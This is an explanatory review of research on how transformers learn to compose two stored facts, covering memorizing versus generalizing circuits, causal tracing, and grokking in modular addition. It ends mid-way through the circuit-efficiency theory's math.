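# How transformers learn to compose stored facts: training phases and competing circuits

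## Composed facts, and the data used to study how they are learned

A language model stores facts in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and some questions require combining two of those facts. For example, answering "In what year was the director of *Jaws* born?" requires the facts that Steven Spielberg directed *Jaws* and that Spielberg was born in 1946. Researchers call this a two-hop question, where each fact is one hop. They call Spielberg, who connects the two facts but isn't named in the question, the bridge entity.

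A model that answers 1946 immediately, without writing out any steps, could have reached it in two ways. It may have seen a phrase like "the director of *Jaws*, born in 1946" in its training text and stored the answer as a single fact. Or it may have recalled Spielberg from the first part of the question and then recalled 1946 from Spielberg. Both methods give the same reply, so telling them apart takes a new question, where the model knows both facts but has never seen the answer that joins them. Only the two-step method works on such a question. Since 2024, a series of experiments has followed transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, as they shift from the first method to the second, which happens late in training and, for some facts, not at all.

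Deployed models answer such questions unevenly. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) tested three families of open models, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, with written reasoning switched off. They used only facts that each model could recall individually. The models composed two facts from memory 37 to 64% of the time, against 100% when the prompt supplied the facts. Progress has been quick. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026) reports that GPT-4 answers 9.7% of two-hop questions correctly, while Gemini 3 Pro answers 60% correctly when meaningless filler text follows the question. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could answer many questions of roughly four or five hops, according to *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* (2026). These tests cannot show how training produced the ability, because the testers do not know which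 composed sentences were in the models' training data.

### What happens inside the network

A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the experiments covered here, a two-hop question has three tokens: a head entity h, a first relation r1 and a second relation r2. For *Jaws*, they would be "Jaws", "director" and "year of birth". At each token's position, the network holds a list of numbers called the hidden state, which each layer revises. "Layer 5 at r1" means the hidden state at the first relation after five layers. The network produces its answer from the last layer's hidden state at the last token. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024), which supplied the data and much of the vocabulary for this line of work, used 8 layers and hidden states of 768 numbers.

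Information passes between positions through attention, which lets a layer bring information from other positions into the current one. Under causal masking, each position can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. The hidden state at r1 therefore depends only on h and r1, and is identical whether the input stops there, as in a question about a single fact, or continues to r2. *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2025) points out that training on the single fact "*Jaws*, director, Spielberg" thus shapes the same state from which a two-hop answer would have to retrieve the bridge, Spielberg. Training on "Spielberg, year of birth, 1946" doesn't help the second hop in this way, because Spielberg enters that fact as a token at the bottom of the network, while in the two-hop question he is represented only in a hidden state some layers up.

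A circuit is a part of a network's computation that produces a given behaviour. The two ways of answering correspond to two circuits, which Wang and colleagues call the memorizing circuit, C_mem, and the generalizing circuit, C_gen. C_mem maps the whole question (h, r1, r2) directly to a stored answer. C_gen recalls the bridge b from h and r1, then the answer t from b and r2. One network can contain both circuits. Wang and colleagues attribute the slow shift from C_mem to C_gen to efficiency, because C_gen can fit the same training examples with less total weight.

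That cost counts because of weight decay, a training rule that shrinks every weight a little at each step. In the version these experiments use, each step replaces a weight w by

(1 − ηλ)w − ηu

where η is the learning rate, λ the strength of the decay and u the correction that reduces the model's errors. Wang and colleagues set η to 0.0001 and λ to 0.1, so the decay removes one part in 100,000 per step. That sounds negligible. But a weight that the corrections no longer support would lose half its size in about 69,000 steps at that rate, and Wang and colleagues trained for as many as 2 million.

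To find out which circuit is at work, researchers need to look for the bridge inside the network. One tool for this is the logit lens, which treats a hidden state from the middle of the network as if it were the final one. The researcher multiplies the state by the output matrix, usually after a normalization step, and sees which token scores highest. If "Spielberg" scores highest at r1 in layer 5, the state there holds the bridge in readable form, but later layers may not use it.

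Patching tests what a hidden state carries by replacing it with a state from another run and observing the output. Suppose a researcher copies the state at "director" from a run on *Titanic* into a run on *Jaws*. If the answer changes from 1946 to 1954, James Cameron's birth year, then the copied state carried the director and the rest of the network used it. Ye and colleagues apply this strict test, requiring the output to be exactly the answer that the transplanted bridge entity implies. Wang and colleagues, who call their version causal tracing, count how often the swap changes the answer at all, which shows that the state matters but not what it holds.

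Grokking is when a model starts to answer new questions correctly long after it has fitted its training set. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, found it in small arithmetic tasks. A transformer trained on half of the table for division modulo 97 answered that half almost perfectly within 1,000 steps, but needed close to a million steps to do as well on the other half. The term describes how accuracy on the two halves changes during training and doesn't explain what changed inside the network.

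### Why the facts are invented

With real facts, a correct answer is hard to interpret because the composed answer may have appeared in the training text, or the question may give it away, as when a person's name hints at a country of birth. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, ruled out both explanations by teaching made-up facts to existing models, including Llama 3 8B. The models failed to compose two made-up facts, but could succeed when one was made up and the other natural. Whatever its cause, this difference suggests that a model's earlier training affects the outcome, and an experimenter who starts from an existing model cannot inspect that training. Training a model from scratch avoids this problem and also lets the experimenter save the network at any step and examine its internals.

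Small models are also more practical to study. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) finds that in ordinary pretraining, latent two-hop recall only begins to develop in its largest runs, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of text. Nobody can repeat a run of that size dozens of times to change one factor. Wang and colleagues needed at most 96 hours per run for their small models. Ye and colleagues allowed up to three weeks so they could study later stages of training.

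The drawback of artificial data is that it differs from real language. Wang and colleagues concede this, but argue that a firm result in an artificial setting is more useful than a doubtful one in a realistic setting. That is a fair defence of the method, though it doesn't establish how far the results apply to real language.

### The shared data set

Most of the experiments use a recipe that Wang and colleagues devised. Ye and colleagues, *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) and *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) reuse it at the same size. The recipe has 2,000 entities and 200 relations, each a single token with no meaning of its own. Every entity gets 20 relations at random, and each of these leads to a randomly chosen entity. This gives 40,000 atomic facts, each a triple (h, r, b) of a subject, a relation and the object they determine.

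A random split then divides the facts into 38,000 in-distribution (ID) facts, 95% of the total, and 2,000 out-of-distribution (OOD) facts. The model trains on all of them as single facts and learns both groups, but the composed training examples use only ID facts for their two hops.

How many two-hop questions does such a world contain? Each of the 40,000 facts ends at an entity with 20 facts of its own, which makes 800,000 chains. The split fixes how they divide, up to small random variation:

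- ID then ID: 0.95 × 0.95 × 800,000 = 722,000
- OOD then ID: 0.05 × 0.95 × 800,000 = 38,000
- ID then OOD: 0.95 × 0.05 × 800,000 = 38,000
- OOD then OOD: 0.05 × 0.05 × 800,000 = 2,000

The training set contains 273,600 chains from the first group, about 38% of it, and none from the other three.

The letter φ stands for the number of composed training examples divided by the number of ID facts, here 273,600 / 38,000 = 7.2. It has a concrete reading. Every composed example uses one ID fact as its first hop and one as its second, so an average ID fact appears 7.2 times in each role. Training on every available ID-then-ID chain would raise φ to 19, and Wang and colleagues tried values up to 18. (One later study on the same kind of data, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, uses φ for the proportion of ID to OOD facts instead.)

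Each relation in this world occurs in about 200 facts, so a model that ignored h and r1 and guessed at random among the objects of r2 would be right about once in 200 attempts.

A reader may question two choices in the recipe. The first is the high φ and small share of OOD facts, which Ye and colleagues defend as plausible for real text, where they expect most entities to occur in rich contexts and a minority in isolation, but they measure neither. The second is that the model learns only from its prediction of the final entity, whereas language models learn to predict every token. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, warn that findings from final-entity training need not hold for next-token training. Dataset size also varies between studies, and *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) keeps the 95:5 split but uses 200 entities and 20 relations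 in its main experiments.

### Four kinds of question

Two letters name each kind of question, the first for the first hop and the second for the second, with I for an ID fact and O for an OOD fact. Four facts around one bridge entity are enough to show all of them:

```
Anna ── mother (ID) ────┐           ┌── birthplace (ID) ──► Delft
                        ├──► Beth ──┤
Carl ── teacher (OOD) ──┘           └── employer (OOD) ───► Fenwick
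```

The labels apply to facts, not people. Beth appears in facts of both kinds, as nearly every entity in the real data set does.

| Type | Question | Answer | Chains in the shared data |
|---|---|---|---|
| II | Where was Anna's mother born? | Delft | 722,000, of which 273,600 in training |
| OI | Where was Carl's teacher born? | Delft | 38,000 |
| IO | Who employs Anna's mother? | Fenwick | 38,000 |
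| OO | Who employs Carl's teacher? | Fenwick | 2,000 |

Success on an II question shows that the model combined facts in some way only if training left that chain out, since otherwise the model could have stored the answer. Even then, its second hop may work only for facts it has practised in that role. Zhang and Chen count a second hop limited to practised bridges as a form of memorization, which is a stricter standard than most of this literature uses.

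For an OI question, the model has learned who Carl's teacher is, but no training example required it to go on from that fact to another. To answer, it must reach Beth in a form that the second hop can use. It has already practised the second hop, from Beth to Delft. For an IO question, the model has practised the hop to Beth, but must then recall her employer from a hidden state, having only ever done so from the token "Beth". An OO question combines both difficulties, so only consistent success on OO questions would show that a model can compose any two facts it has stored. Standard transformers learn to answer new II questions and, much later, OI questions, but fail on IO and OO questions. Ye and colleagues call fitting the training set Phase I, success on II questions Phase II, and success on OI questions Phase III.

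Ye and colleagues list 3,000 test questions of each type, but a graph of this size should contain only about 2,000 OO chains, and Kohli and colleagues report nearly 2,000 for theirs. This discrepancy matters little for standard transformers, whose accuracy on OO questions stays near zero.

Papers use the label "OOD" for different kinds of questions. Wang and colleagues use it for OO questions. *DiscoLoop* (2026) and Zhang and Chen build two graphs that share no entities, draw all composed training examples from one, and call every two-hop question on the other OOD. Both hops are then unpractised, as in an OO question, but the bridge is unpractised too. In the shared data set, an average entity serves as the bridge in about 137 training examples, so a model given an OO question involving Beth has already used her as a bridge many times, through other facts. In the two-graph design, the model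 has never used any entity in the question as a bridge.

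## The 2024 two-hop experiment: answers to new questions come late

Wang and colleagues trained a transformer on single facts and some of their compositions, and continued long after it had fitted all of this training data. Throughout training, they tested it on compositions it had never seen. The model follows the design of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, and has 8 layers with 12 attention heads each. They used AdamW, a standard optimizer that applies weight decay in the form given earlier. Each training step used 512 examples, and the learning rate rose to its full value over the first 2,000 steps.

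In the main run φ was 7.2, and one pass through the 313,600 training examples took a little over 600 steps. The experiment tested the model on new II questions and on OO questions. It did not test OI or IO questions, so it could not have detected progress on either.

Training accuracy passed 99% on both single facts and compositions at about 14,000 steps, or some 23 passes through the data. Up to that point, the model's accuracy on new II questions had never exceeded 9.2%. It kept rising with further training and came close to 100% after about 50 times as many steps (roughly 700,000, or more than 1,100 passes). OO accuracy stayed at zero. Wang and colleagues extended the run to 2 million steps, over 3,200 passes, and saw no sign of improvement.

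The 9.2% figure is low but well above the roughly 0.5% that guessing among the objects of r2 would yield, so the model could already answer some new questions before it had finished fitting the old ones. Accuracy on new questions rose in a long climb that had begun by the time training accuracy levelled off, not in the sudden jump that the word "grokking" suggests. Plots with a logarithmic time axis make the rise look more sudden because they squeeze the later steps together.

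In *Grokking of Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, the NeurIPS version of their paper, Wang, Yue and colleagues give no error bars. They say that they did not repeat their runs extensively, but that preliminary checks suggested chance differences mattered little. Other groups have since repeated the experiment. Zhang and colleagues trained the same kind of model at the same φ for 3.5 million steps. They used four processors that each handled 1,024 examples per step, so their model went through about 14 times as many examples as the longest 2024 run. Correct answers to new II questions again came late. Accuracy on IO and OO questions remained near chance to the end, so the failure on OO questions is not due to stopping training too early. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* reports the same failure on OO questions in a smaller world and with weaker weight decay.

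### More compositions per fact, or just more data?

The delay depends heavily on φ. Wang and colleagues trained models at six values, keeping the 2,000 entities and their facts fixed and changing only how many compositions the training set included:

| φ | Composed training examples | Share of all II chains |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 136,800 | 19% |
| 5.4 | 205,200 | 28% |
| 7.2 | 273,600 | 38% |
| 9.0 | 342,000 | 47% |
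| 12.6 | 478,800 | 66% |
| 18.0 | 684,000 | 95% |

The higher the ratio, the sooner the model answered new II questions. At φ = 18 it reached 96.7% on them before its training accuracy had levelled off, so there was almost no delay. Every model fitted its training set within 25,000 steps, though higher ratios took somewhat longer, and none answered OO questions. The long delay therefore occurs when compositions are scarce relative to the facts they use, and is not inherent to learning to compose facts.

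Raising φ also enlarges the training set, however. Earlier work on grokking had proposed that a network shifts from memorizing to generalizing above a critical data size, and that more data beyond that point speeds up the shift. To separate the effect of φ from that of size, Wang and colleagues held φ at 9.0 and trained on worlds of 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000 entities. The training set grew fivefold, from 382,000 to 1.91 million examples, but the curve for new II questions trailed the training curve by about the same distance each time. They concluded that the distribution of the data, meaning the mix of facts and compositions, is the deciding factor rather than the amount.

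One qualification to that conclusion is that they measured time in passes through the data. With 512 examples per step, a pass through the largest training set takes five times as many steps as a pass through the smallest, so a bigger world does take more computation, even though the model has to see each example roughly the same number of times. This helps reconcile their result with an apparently opposite one in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, where a model learned more slowly on the full graph of 2,000 entities than on one of 200. Both models in that comparison trained for the same number of steps, so the one on the smaller graph saw each example about ten times as often. The smaller graph is also denser, since each of its entities has all 20 relations, while an entity in the full graph has 20 out of 200.

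The other qualification is that the experiments can't show whether the model needs many compositions per fact or needs to see a large share of all possible compositions. Every entity has 20 relations, so the number of possible II chains is 19 times the number of ID facts, however many entities there are. A φ of 9.0 therefore means that training covers 47% of the possible chains, whether the world has 2,000 entities or 10,000. Varying the number of relations per entity would distinguish the two explanations.

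### Larger models and two-part names

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the result depended on the small model or on the artificial vocabulary. For the first check, they trained models of 24 and 36 layers, with hidden states of 1,024 and 1,280 numbers, at three values of φ. The larger models needed fewer steps and otherwise behaved like the small one. But the published curves end at about 30,000 steps, which covers only the beginning of the wait at the lower ratios. The check therefore gives little evidence about whether a larger model would eventually answer OO questions.

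In the second check, each entity had a two-token name, like a first name and a surname, so different entities could share a token. Up to 40 entities shared each first name and each surname. The more entities shared each token, the later the model learned to answer new II questions, but it always did eventually.

In this variant, a model that answers a single fact about Anna's mother has to produce only the first part of the name straight after the relation, and can supply the second part one token later. In a two-hop question it can't leave the second part until later, because the next token is r2. Wang and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a hidden state, to find the second part of the bridge entity's name in the layer-5 state at r1. The probe's accuracy improved throughout the climb and was perfect by the end. So when names have several parts, as they usually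 do in real text, part of the first hop develops late too, which Wang and colleagues suggest may lengthen the delay.

### Tracing an answer through the network

Wang and colleagues examined copies of the model saved at different points in training to see what changed inside it. They used the setting with φ = 9.0 and 300 composed examples drawn at random from the training set. The model answers these examples correctly once training accuracy levels off, so any change they found after that was in how it produced the answer.

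Causal tracing, the version of patching used in this experiment, has three steps. An example is the question of where Anna's mother was born, with the answer Delft, where the state of interest is the one at "mother" in layer 5.

1. Run the question normally and record every hidden state.
2. Replace the token at the position of interest, here "mother", with another relation chosen at random, such that the model's answer changes. Record the hidden states of this altered run.
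3. Run the original question again, but put the altered run's layer-5 state at that position in place of the normal one. Let the remaining layers compute as usual, and check whether the answer is still Delft.

The causal strength of that state is the share of the 300 examples in which the answer changes. Wang and colleagues measured it for layers 1 to 7 at all three positions.

The random choice in step 2 affects how to interpret the numbers. The only condition Wang and colleagues describe is that the new relation must change the prediction. Since an entity has 20 of the 200 relations, Anna doesn't have most of the relations that could be chosen, and in those cases the transplanted state may not represent any person. They therefore rely on the logit lens to find out what a state holds.

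The circuit they found after the long climb runs through layers 0, 5 and 8, where layer 0 is the input. Those three layers have nine states between them, one for each position. The last-layer states at h and r1 drop out because nothing passes from them to the answer. The layer-5 state at h drops out because swapping it has no appreciable effect. Changing h or r1 also leaves the layer-5 state at r2 as it was, which removes two more connections. What remains is this:

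```
Position:        h             r1                 r2

Layer 8                                        answer t

↗    ↑
Layer 5                     bridge b ───────      r2
                          ↗    ↑                  ↑
Layer 0          h ──────      r1                 r2
```

The lower layers look up the first fact from h and r1 and store the bridge entity in the layer-5 state at r1. The state at r2 keeps the second relation, which can't be applied until the bridge entity is available. The upper layers then combine the two to produce the answer.

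An experiment by Zhang and colleagues supports this division of labour with a different method. In a model they trained themselves, they blocked attention from r2 to r1 in three neighbouring layers at a time. Blocking it in the lower layers hardly affected two-hop answers, but blocking it in layers 6 to 8 reduced accuracy to almost zero. For single facts, by contrast, the model depended on attention to the subject in the lower layers but not in the upper ones. The second hop therefore takes place in layers that, for a single fact, do little more than pass on an answer already found.

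### What grows during the long wait

After identifying the finished circuit, Wang and colleagues examined earlier copies of the network to see which parts of the circuit were already there when training accuracy levelled off. Two parts were weak at that point and strengthened later.

The first was the causal link from the layer-5 state at r1 to the answer, which strengthened smoothly during the wait. Swapping that state rarely changed the answer at the start but usually did by the end.

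The second was the trace of r2 in the layer-5 state at r2's position. Wang and colleagues measured it with the logit lens and mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 divided by the token's rank, so a token that always ranks tenth scores 0.1. The score for r2 rose during the climb. A plausible reading is that the early network had begun to work out the answer at this position below layer 5, mixing r2 with the rest of the question, and that the later network keeps r2 intact for use in higher layers.

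The bridge entity, by contrast, ranked high in the layer-5 state at r1 throughout, even at the start, when the model failed on most new questions. This is because the question shares its state at r1 with the single fact "Anna, mother, Beth", so the network would have to produce Beth from that state even if it had never seen a two-hop question. Finding the bridge in the hidden state is therefore no sign that the model is composing facts. The model learns the first hop almost entirely by learning the single facts. The second hop forms later, when the upper layers become able to take the bridge from a hidden state and use it to look up the second fact.

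"Throughout" here means from the point where training accuracy levels off. Zhang and colleagues examined an earlier checkpoint of their own run, labelled 3k, and found that the answer already had a substantial probability at r2 while the bridge had not yet clearly formed at r1. By the checkpoint labelled 100k, the results matched those of the final model. Part of the difference may be due to Zhang and colleagues tracking the probability that the logit lens assigns to the bridge, whereas Wang and colleagues tracked its rank. A token can rank first with a modest probability.

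### Was the model memorizing before that?

Wang and colleagues infer from the weak early link that the model was at first "very likely mostly memorizing" its composed training examples, going straight from (h, r1, r2) to t. If the model found Delft by way of Beth, disturbing the state that holds Beth should change the answer. At the start of the wait it rarely does, even though Beth is readable there, so the model isn't relying on that state to answer this training question.

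This rules out the finished circuit as the source of most early answers, but it doesn't rule out every two-step computation. For instance, the last position might collect the bridge from r1 below layer 5, so that swapping the layer-5 state would come too late to matter. The stricter patching test of Ye and colleagues makes this unlikely. While the model was still failing on new questions, the test's success rate was close to zero at every layer and position, even though the logit lens could read the bridge at layer 5 in 92.1% of cases where it came from an ID fact.

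A stored answer can also hide a weak second circuit, which is a harder problem. Causal tracing registers a change only when a different token comes out on top. Suppose the model has stored Delft firmly and has also begun to compute it through Beth. Replacing Beth removes the second route's support for Delft, but Delft still comes out on top, so the measured strength is zero. All 300 examples came from the training set, where stored answers can hide the second route in this way. A sharper test would have been to trace the few new II questions that the model already answered correctly, since it can't have stored those answers. Without that test, the weak link shows only that the two-step route did not yet decide the answers. The route may already have begun to form, and an II accuracy of up to 9.2% before training accuracy levelled off suggests that it had.

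After the climb, swapping the bridge state changes the model's answers even to training questions, whose answers it presumably once stored. So the stored answer no longer determines the output when the bridge is wrong. Here too, the measurement can't show whether the network has erased the stored answer or still holds it but gives it less weight than the answer computed from the bridge.

The best evidence for early memorization is perhaps the difference in accuracy between trained and new questions. At 14,000 steps, the model correctly answered over 99% of the composed questions it had trained on, but under 10% of new ones built from the same facts in the same roles. By then, the average ID fact had served as the second hop in about seven training examples. If the model had reached its training answers through a general two-step computation, it would probably have answered the new questions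 correctly too.

He and colleagues argue instead that the two-step path for ID facts is in place early, and that the late phase of training fits more facts into it. However, they studied only models that reuse the same layers, and the delay they examined concerns OOD facts. They also warn that their findings may not extend to standard transformers, so their work does not yet overturn the account of this experiment.

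Wang and colleagues also found that stronger weight decay speeds up the change of method, as their efficiency explanation predicts.

### Where OO questions fail

The circuit also shows where the model fails on OO questions. When Wang and colleagues gave the trained model such questions, the layer-5 states held the bridge entity and r2, just as they do for II questions. The model identifies Carl's teacher, Beth, and represents the relation "employer", but the upper layers don't retrieve Fenwick. Wang and colleagues explain this by where the network stores its facts. It learned "Beth, employer, Fenwick" as a single fact, which the lower layers can handle, and no training example required the upper layers to retrieve it. The researchers also report that sharing weights between lower and upper layers allows some success on OO questions, and that standard transformers do generalize to OOD facts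 when the task is to compare two entities.

If this explanation is right, teaching the missing facts to only the upper layers should repair the failure. Zhang and colleagues tested this on their fully trained model. They collected the layer-5 states that represent each entity and each relation, fed the pairs that make up the OOD facts directly into layer 6, and trained layers 6 to 8 to output the right object. Rounds of ordinary training in between preserved the model's existing abilities. Training never included a composed example that involved an OOD fact. Accuracy on IO and OO questions rose substantially within 7,750 steps, compared with 3.5 million steps in the original run. This strongly supports the claim that the lower layers had already been supplying usable bridges.

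*Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* reports a similar result from changing only the data. Its training set repeats each single fact with a meaningless placeholder in front, which puts the subject in the position r1 has in a two-hop question and the relation in the position of r2. On the graph of 200 entities, OO accuracy rose to 100% late in training, while without the extra format it stayed near zero. On the full graph, accuracy with the extra format had started to rise but was still below 100% when training stopped.

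Training on OOD facts in the right position was not enough, however. When the extra format covered the OOD facts but not the ID facts, the model still failed on OO questions, and when the training set had no composed examples, it failed on II questions as well. The study's hypothesis is that the ID facts link the composed examples to the new format. Because the ID facts occur in both, the network would tend to treat the two alike, and the OOD facts would then benefit because they also appear in the new format.

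## Modular addition: where the idea of competing circuits was tested

Researchers first tested the efficiency explanation, which Wang and colleagues apply to two-hop questions, on modular addition. Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock; on a clock with 113 hours, 100 plus 20 makes 7. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 such sums, and a network trained on some of them can store each answer or learn the rule, as with two-hop questions. The task is easier to study than composed facts because its rule is so simple that researchers could read the finished algorithm out of the weights, then look for its beginnings in copies of the network saved earlier in training.

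### Addition as rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the sums, about 3,800 examples, and tested it on the rest. Each training step was one full pass through the training examples. Weight decay shrank each weight by 0.1% per step, a hundred times as much as in the two-hop experiment. The network had memorized its training examples by about step 1,400 but needed around 10,000 steps to answer nearly all the others correctly.

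By then it had turned addition into rotation. Suppose the numbers 0 to 112 sit at equal distances around a circle, so that each corresponds to an angle. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, and a total that goes past 112 comes back round to 0 by itself. The network does this in three steps:

1. The input layer represents the number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b in the same way. Here w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number called the frequency.
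2. The middle of the network multiplies these values and combines them into cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and does the same for the sine.
3. The output layer gives each candidate answer c the score cos(w(a+b−c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

With a single frequency, the right answer scores barely higher than some wrong ones. At k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. At k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the two scores rules it out. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). Four other networks that started from different random weights learned the same method, each with its own set of three or four frequencies.

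When Nanda and colleagues deleted the key frequencies from a network's output, the network did no better than guessing. Deleting everything else from the main network's output reduced its error. The rotation method therefore accounts for essentially all of the finished network's correct answers. However, *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) cites earlier work in which some networks learned this "clock" algorithm and others learned a different one, nicknamed "pizza", for the same task.

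### Progress that accuracy does not show

Training reduces a network's loss, a measure of error that depends on how much probability the network gives to the right answers. Loss can change while accuracy stays the same. Knowing the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could split the output into the part that comes from rotation and the part that doesn't, and follow each part through training with its own measure:

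- **Restricted loss** is the loss when only the five frequencies remain. It is low if the rotation circuit could answer alone.
- **Excluded loss** is the loss on the training examples when the five frequencies are gone. It is low if the network could answer from storage alone.

These measures divide the run into three phases:

| Phase | Steps | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
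| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | still high | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

During the 8,000 steps of circuit formation, the network's accuracy barely changed, as it kept answering the training examples correctly and failing on new ones. But excluded loss rose, which means that the network relied less and less on stored answers to get the training examples right. The sum of the squared weights fell during the same period, which Nanda and colleagues take as a sign that weight decay drives the change.

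The model began to answer new sums correctly only during cleanup. The rotation circuit was already in place, but the memorizing circuit also produced scores for sums outside the training data, and those scores favoured wrong answers. Once weight decay had weakened the memorizing circuit enough, the right answers scored highest.

In the two-hop experiment, causal tracing could not rule out that a second circuit was growing while the model still relied on stored answers. In modular addition, such a circuit did grow for most of the run before it affected accuracy. This makes similar hidden growth more plausible for composed facts, although nobody has an equally clean way to separate the two circuits' contributions there.

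The measures can only be computed in hindsight, because they require the frequencies of the finished network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research into the internal workings of networks, describes this procedure as typical and says that researchers have demonstrated it most completely for grokking. Nanda and colleagues also could not predict when the jump would come. Memorization ended at around step 1,400 in all five of their runs, but the timing of the later phases varied.

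*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar sequence in a simpler network without attention. The network first memorizes, then generalizes in two stages, during which weight decay removes leftover noise and sharpens the frequencies.

### What makes a circuit efficient

If stored answers already fit the training set, why does the network replace them? Nanda and colleagues suggested in an appendix that memorizing gets more complex with every added example, while the rule stays the same size. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, developed this idea into a theory that they could test. They argue that three conditions together are enough to produce grokking:

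- The network can fit the training data with either of two circuits, C_mem or C_gen, and only C_gen also works on new examples.
- C_gen is more efficient than C_mem.
- C_gen develops more slowly than C_mem.

A circuit is efficient if it produces large logits from a small parameter norm. A logit is the raw score that the network gives a candidate answer before it converts scores to probabilities. The parameter norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Because the ratio of logit to norm can change as a circuit grows, Varma and colleagues scale circuits to the same average logit and then compare their norms. The circuit with the smaller norm is more efficient.

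Perfect accuracy doesn't end the competition, since larger logits continue to reduce the loss. Suppose the right answer has a logit of 10 and the other 112 candidates have 0. The loss is then about 0.005. Doubling the logit to 20 reduces it to about 0.0000002. Training therefore keeps pushing logits up, and weight decay keeps pushing weights down. The theory writes the total that training minimizes as

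loss on the training data + (α/2) × (parameter norm)²

where α is the strength of weight decay. Shifting weight from C_mem to C_gen lowers this total, because C_gen can supply the same logits for a smaller norm.

To check that the three conditions suffice, Varma and colleagues built a simulation with two fixed answer tables. The general table was right on all examples, and the other was right only on the training examples. Training changed only how much weight each table got. The general table needed half the norm for the same logits but began with a much weaker learning signal. The result looked like grokking, with the general table not growing noticeably until about step 2,500. When they made the general table need more norm than the other for the same logits, it never grew. When both tables could grow equally fast, test loss fell along with training loss. The simulation shows that the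 argument is consistent, but it can't show that real networks contain the two circuits, because its designers put them in by hand.

### Why the size of the training set matters

The theory also has to explain why C_gen would be the more efficient circuit. Varma and colleagues consider what happens when the training set gains one example. If the network's current method already answers that example correctly, nothing has to change and the method stays as efficient as before. If the method gets the example wrong, the network must add something to fit it, which requires more weight or weakens the logits on other examples.

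C_gen already gets new examples right, so its efficiency should not depend on the number of examples. C_mem nearly always has to store a new example separately, so its efficiency should fall as the training set grows. Storing a handful of sums is surely more efficient than building the rotation circuit, but the rotation circuit should be more efficient for thousands of sums. The two circuits are equally efficient at a critical dataset size somewhere in between. The theory predicts grokking above this size, while C_mem should persist below it however long training lasts.

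### How much each circuit keeps

Being more efficient need not mean taking over completely. A small calculation shows what decides this. Let a be the norm of the weights in C_gen and b the norm of those in C_mem, and suppose that the two circuits together must supply a logit of m. Weight decay favours the cheapest way to do so:

minimize a² + b² subject to e_g·aᵏ + e_m·bᵏ = m

Here e_g and e_m are the efficiencies of the two circuits. The exponent k describes how a circuit's output grows with its weights, so doubling all the weights multiplies the output by 2ᵏ.

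**With k = 1, both circuits survive.** At the minimum, an extra bit of logit must cost the same from either circuit. In terms of a Lagrange multiplier μ, this means 2a = μe_g and 2b = μe_m, so

a/b = e_g/e_m

Each circuit keeps weight in proportion to its efficiency. For example, if e_g = 2, e_m = 1 and m = 10, the best split is a = 4 and b = 2, which gives a penalty of 16 + 4 = 20. Using C_gen alone would give a penalty of 25, and C_mem alone 100. Keeping some of the less efficient circuit lowers the total because the penalty grows with the square of each weight, so the first bit of weight in either circuit adds very little.

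**With k = 2, only the more efficient circuit survives.** Write A for a² and B for b². We now minimize A + B subject to e_g·A + e_m·B = m, and both expressions are linear. Each unit of logit adds 1/e_g to A + B if it comes from C_gen and 1/e_m if it comes from C_mem, however much each circuit already supplies. With the same numbers, A + B is 5 for C_gen alone, 10 for C_mem alone, and somewhere in between for any mixture. The network should therefore move everything to C_gen. The split makes no difference only if the efficiencies are exactly equal.

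For values of k below 2, the general result is

a/b = (e_g/e_m)^(1/(2−k))

A twofold advantage in efficiency thus gives C_gen twice the norm of C_mem at k = 1, four times at k = 1.5 and about a thousand times at k = 1.9. Above k = 2, C_gen alone again has the lowest loss, but C_mem alone becomes a local minimum because any small shift towards C_gen raises the loss. A network that began by memorizing could get stuck there.

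Varma and colleagues prove a more general version, for any number of circuits, and reach the same dividing line at 2. In their version, training determines the total logit instead of it being fixed, but this does not affect the best way to split it. Their simulation used an exponent of 1.2 and gave C_mem twice the norm of C_gen. With these values, their formula implies that C_gen supplies eight times as much of the logit as C_mem. Both versions assume that the circuits share no weights and give identical outputs on the training data.

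The exponent, k, is the weakest part of the comparison with real networks. Varma and colleagues take it from simple layered networks, where it equals the number of layers. A one-layer transformer passes its input through at least four weight matrices in succession, so a literal count would put k well above 2 and leave only one circuit. Yet their experiments produced networks that ended up with a mixture of circuits. They present the model as a check on the three conditions, not as a quantitative forecast, which seems right.

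The case k = 2 also suggests why the takeover is slow. Under plain gradient descent, the two norms change at the rates

da/dt = a(2s·e_g − α) and db/dt = b(2s·e_m − α)

where s is the reduction in loss from a little extra logit. Once C_mem has settled, b stops changing, so 2s·e_m = α. Putting this into the equation for C_gen gives

da/dt = α(e_g/e_m − 1)·a

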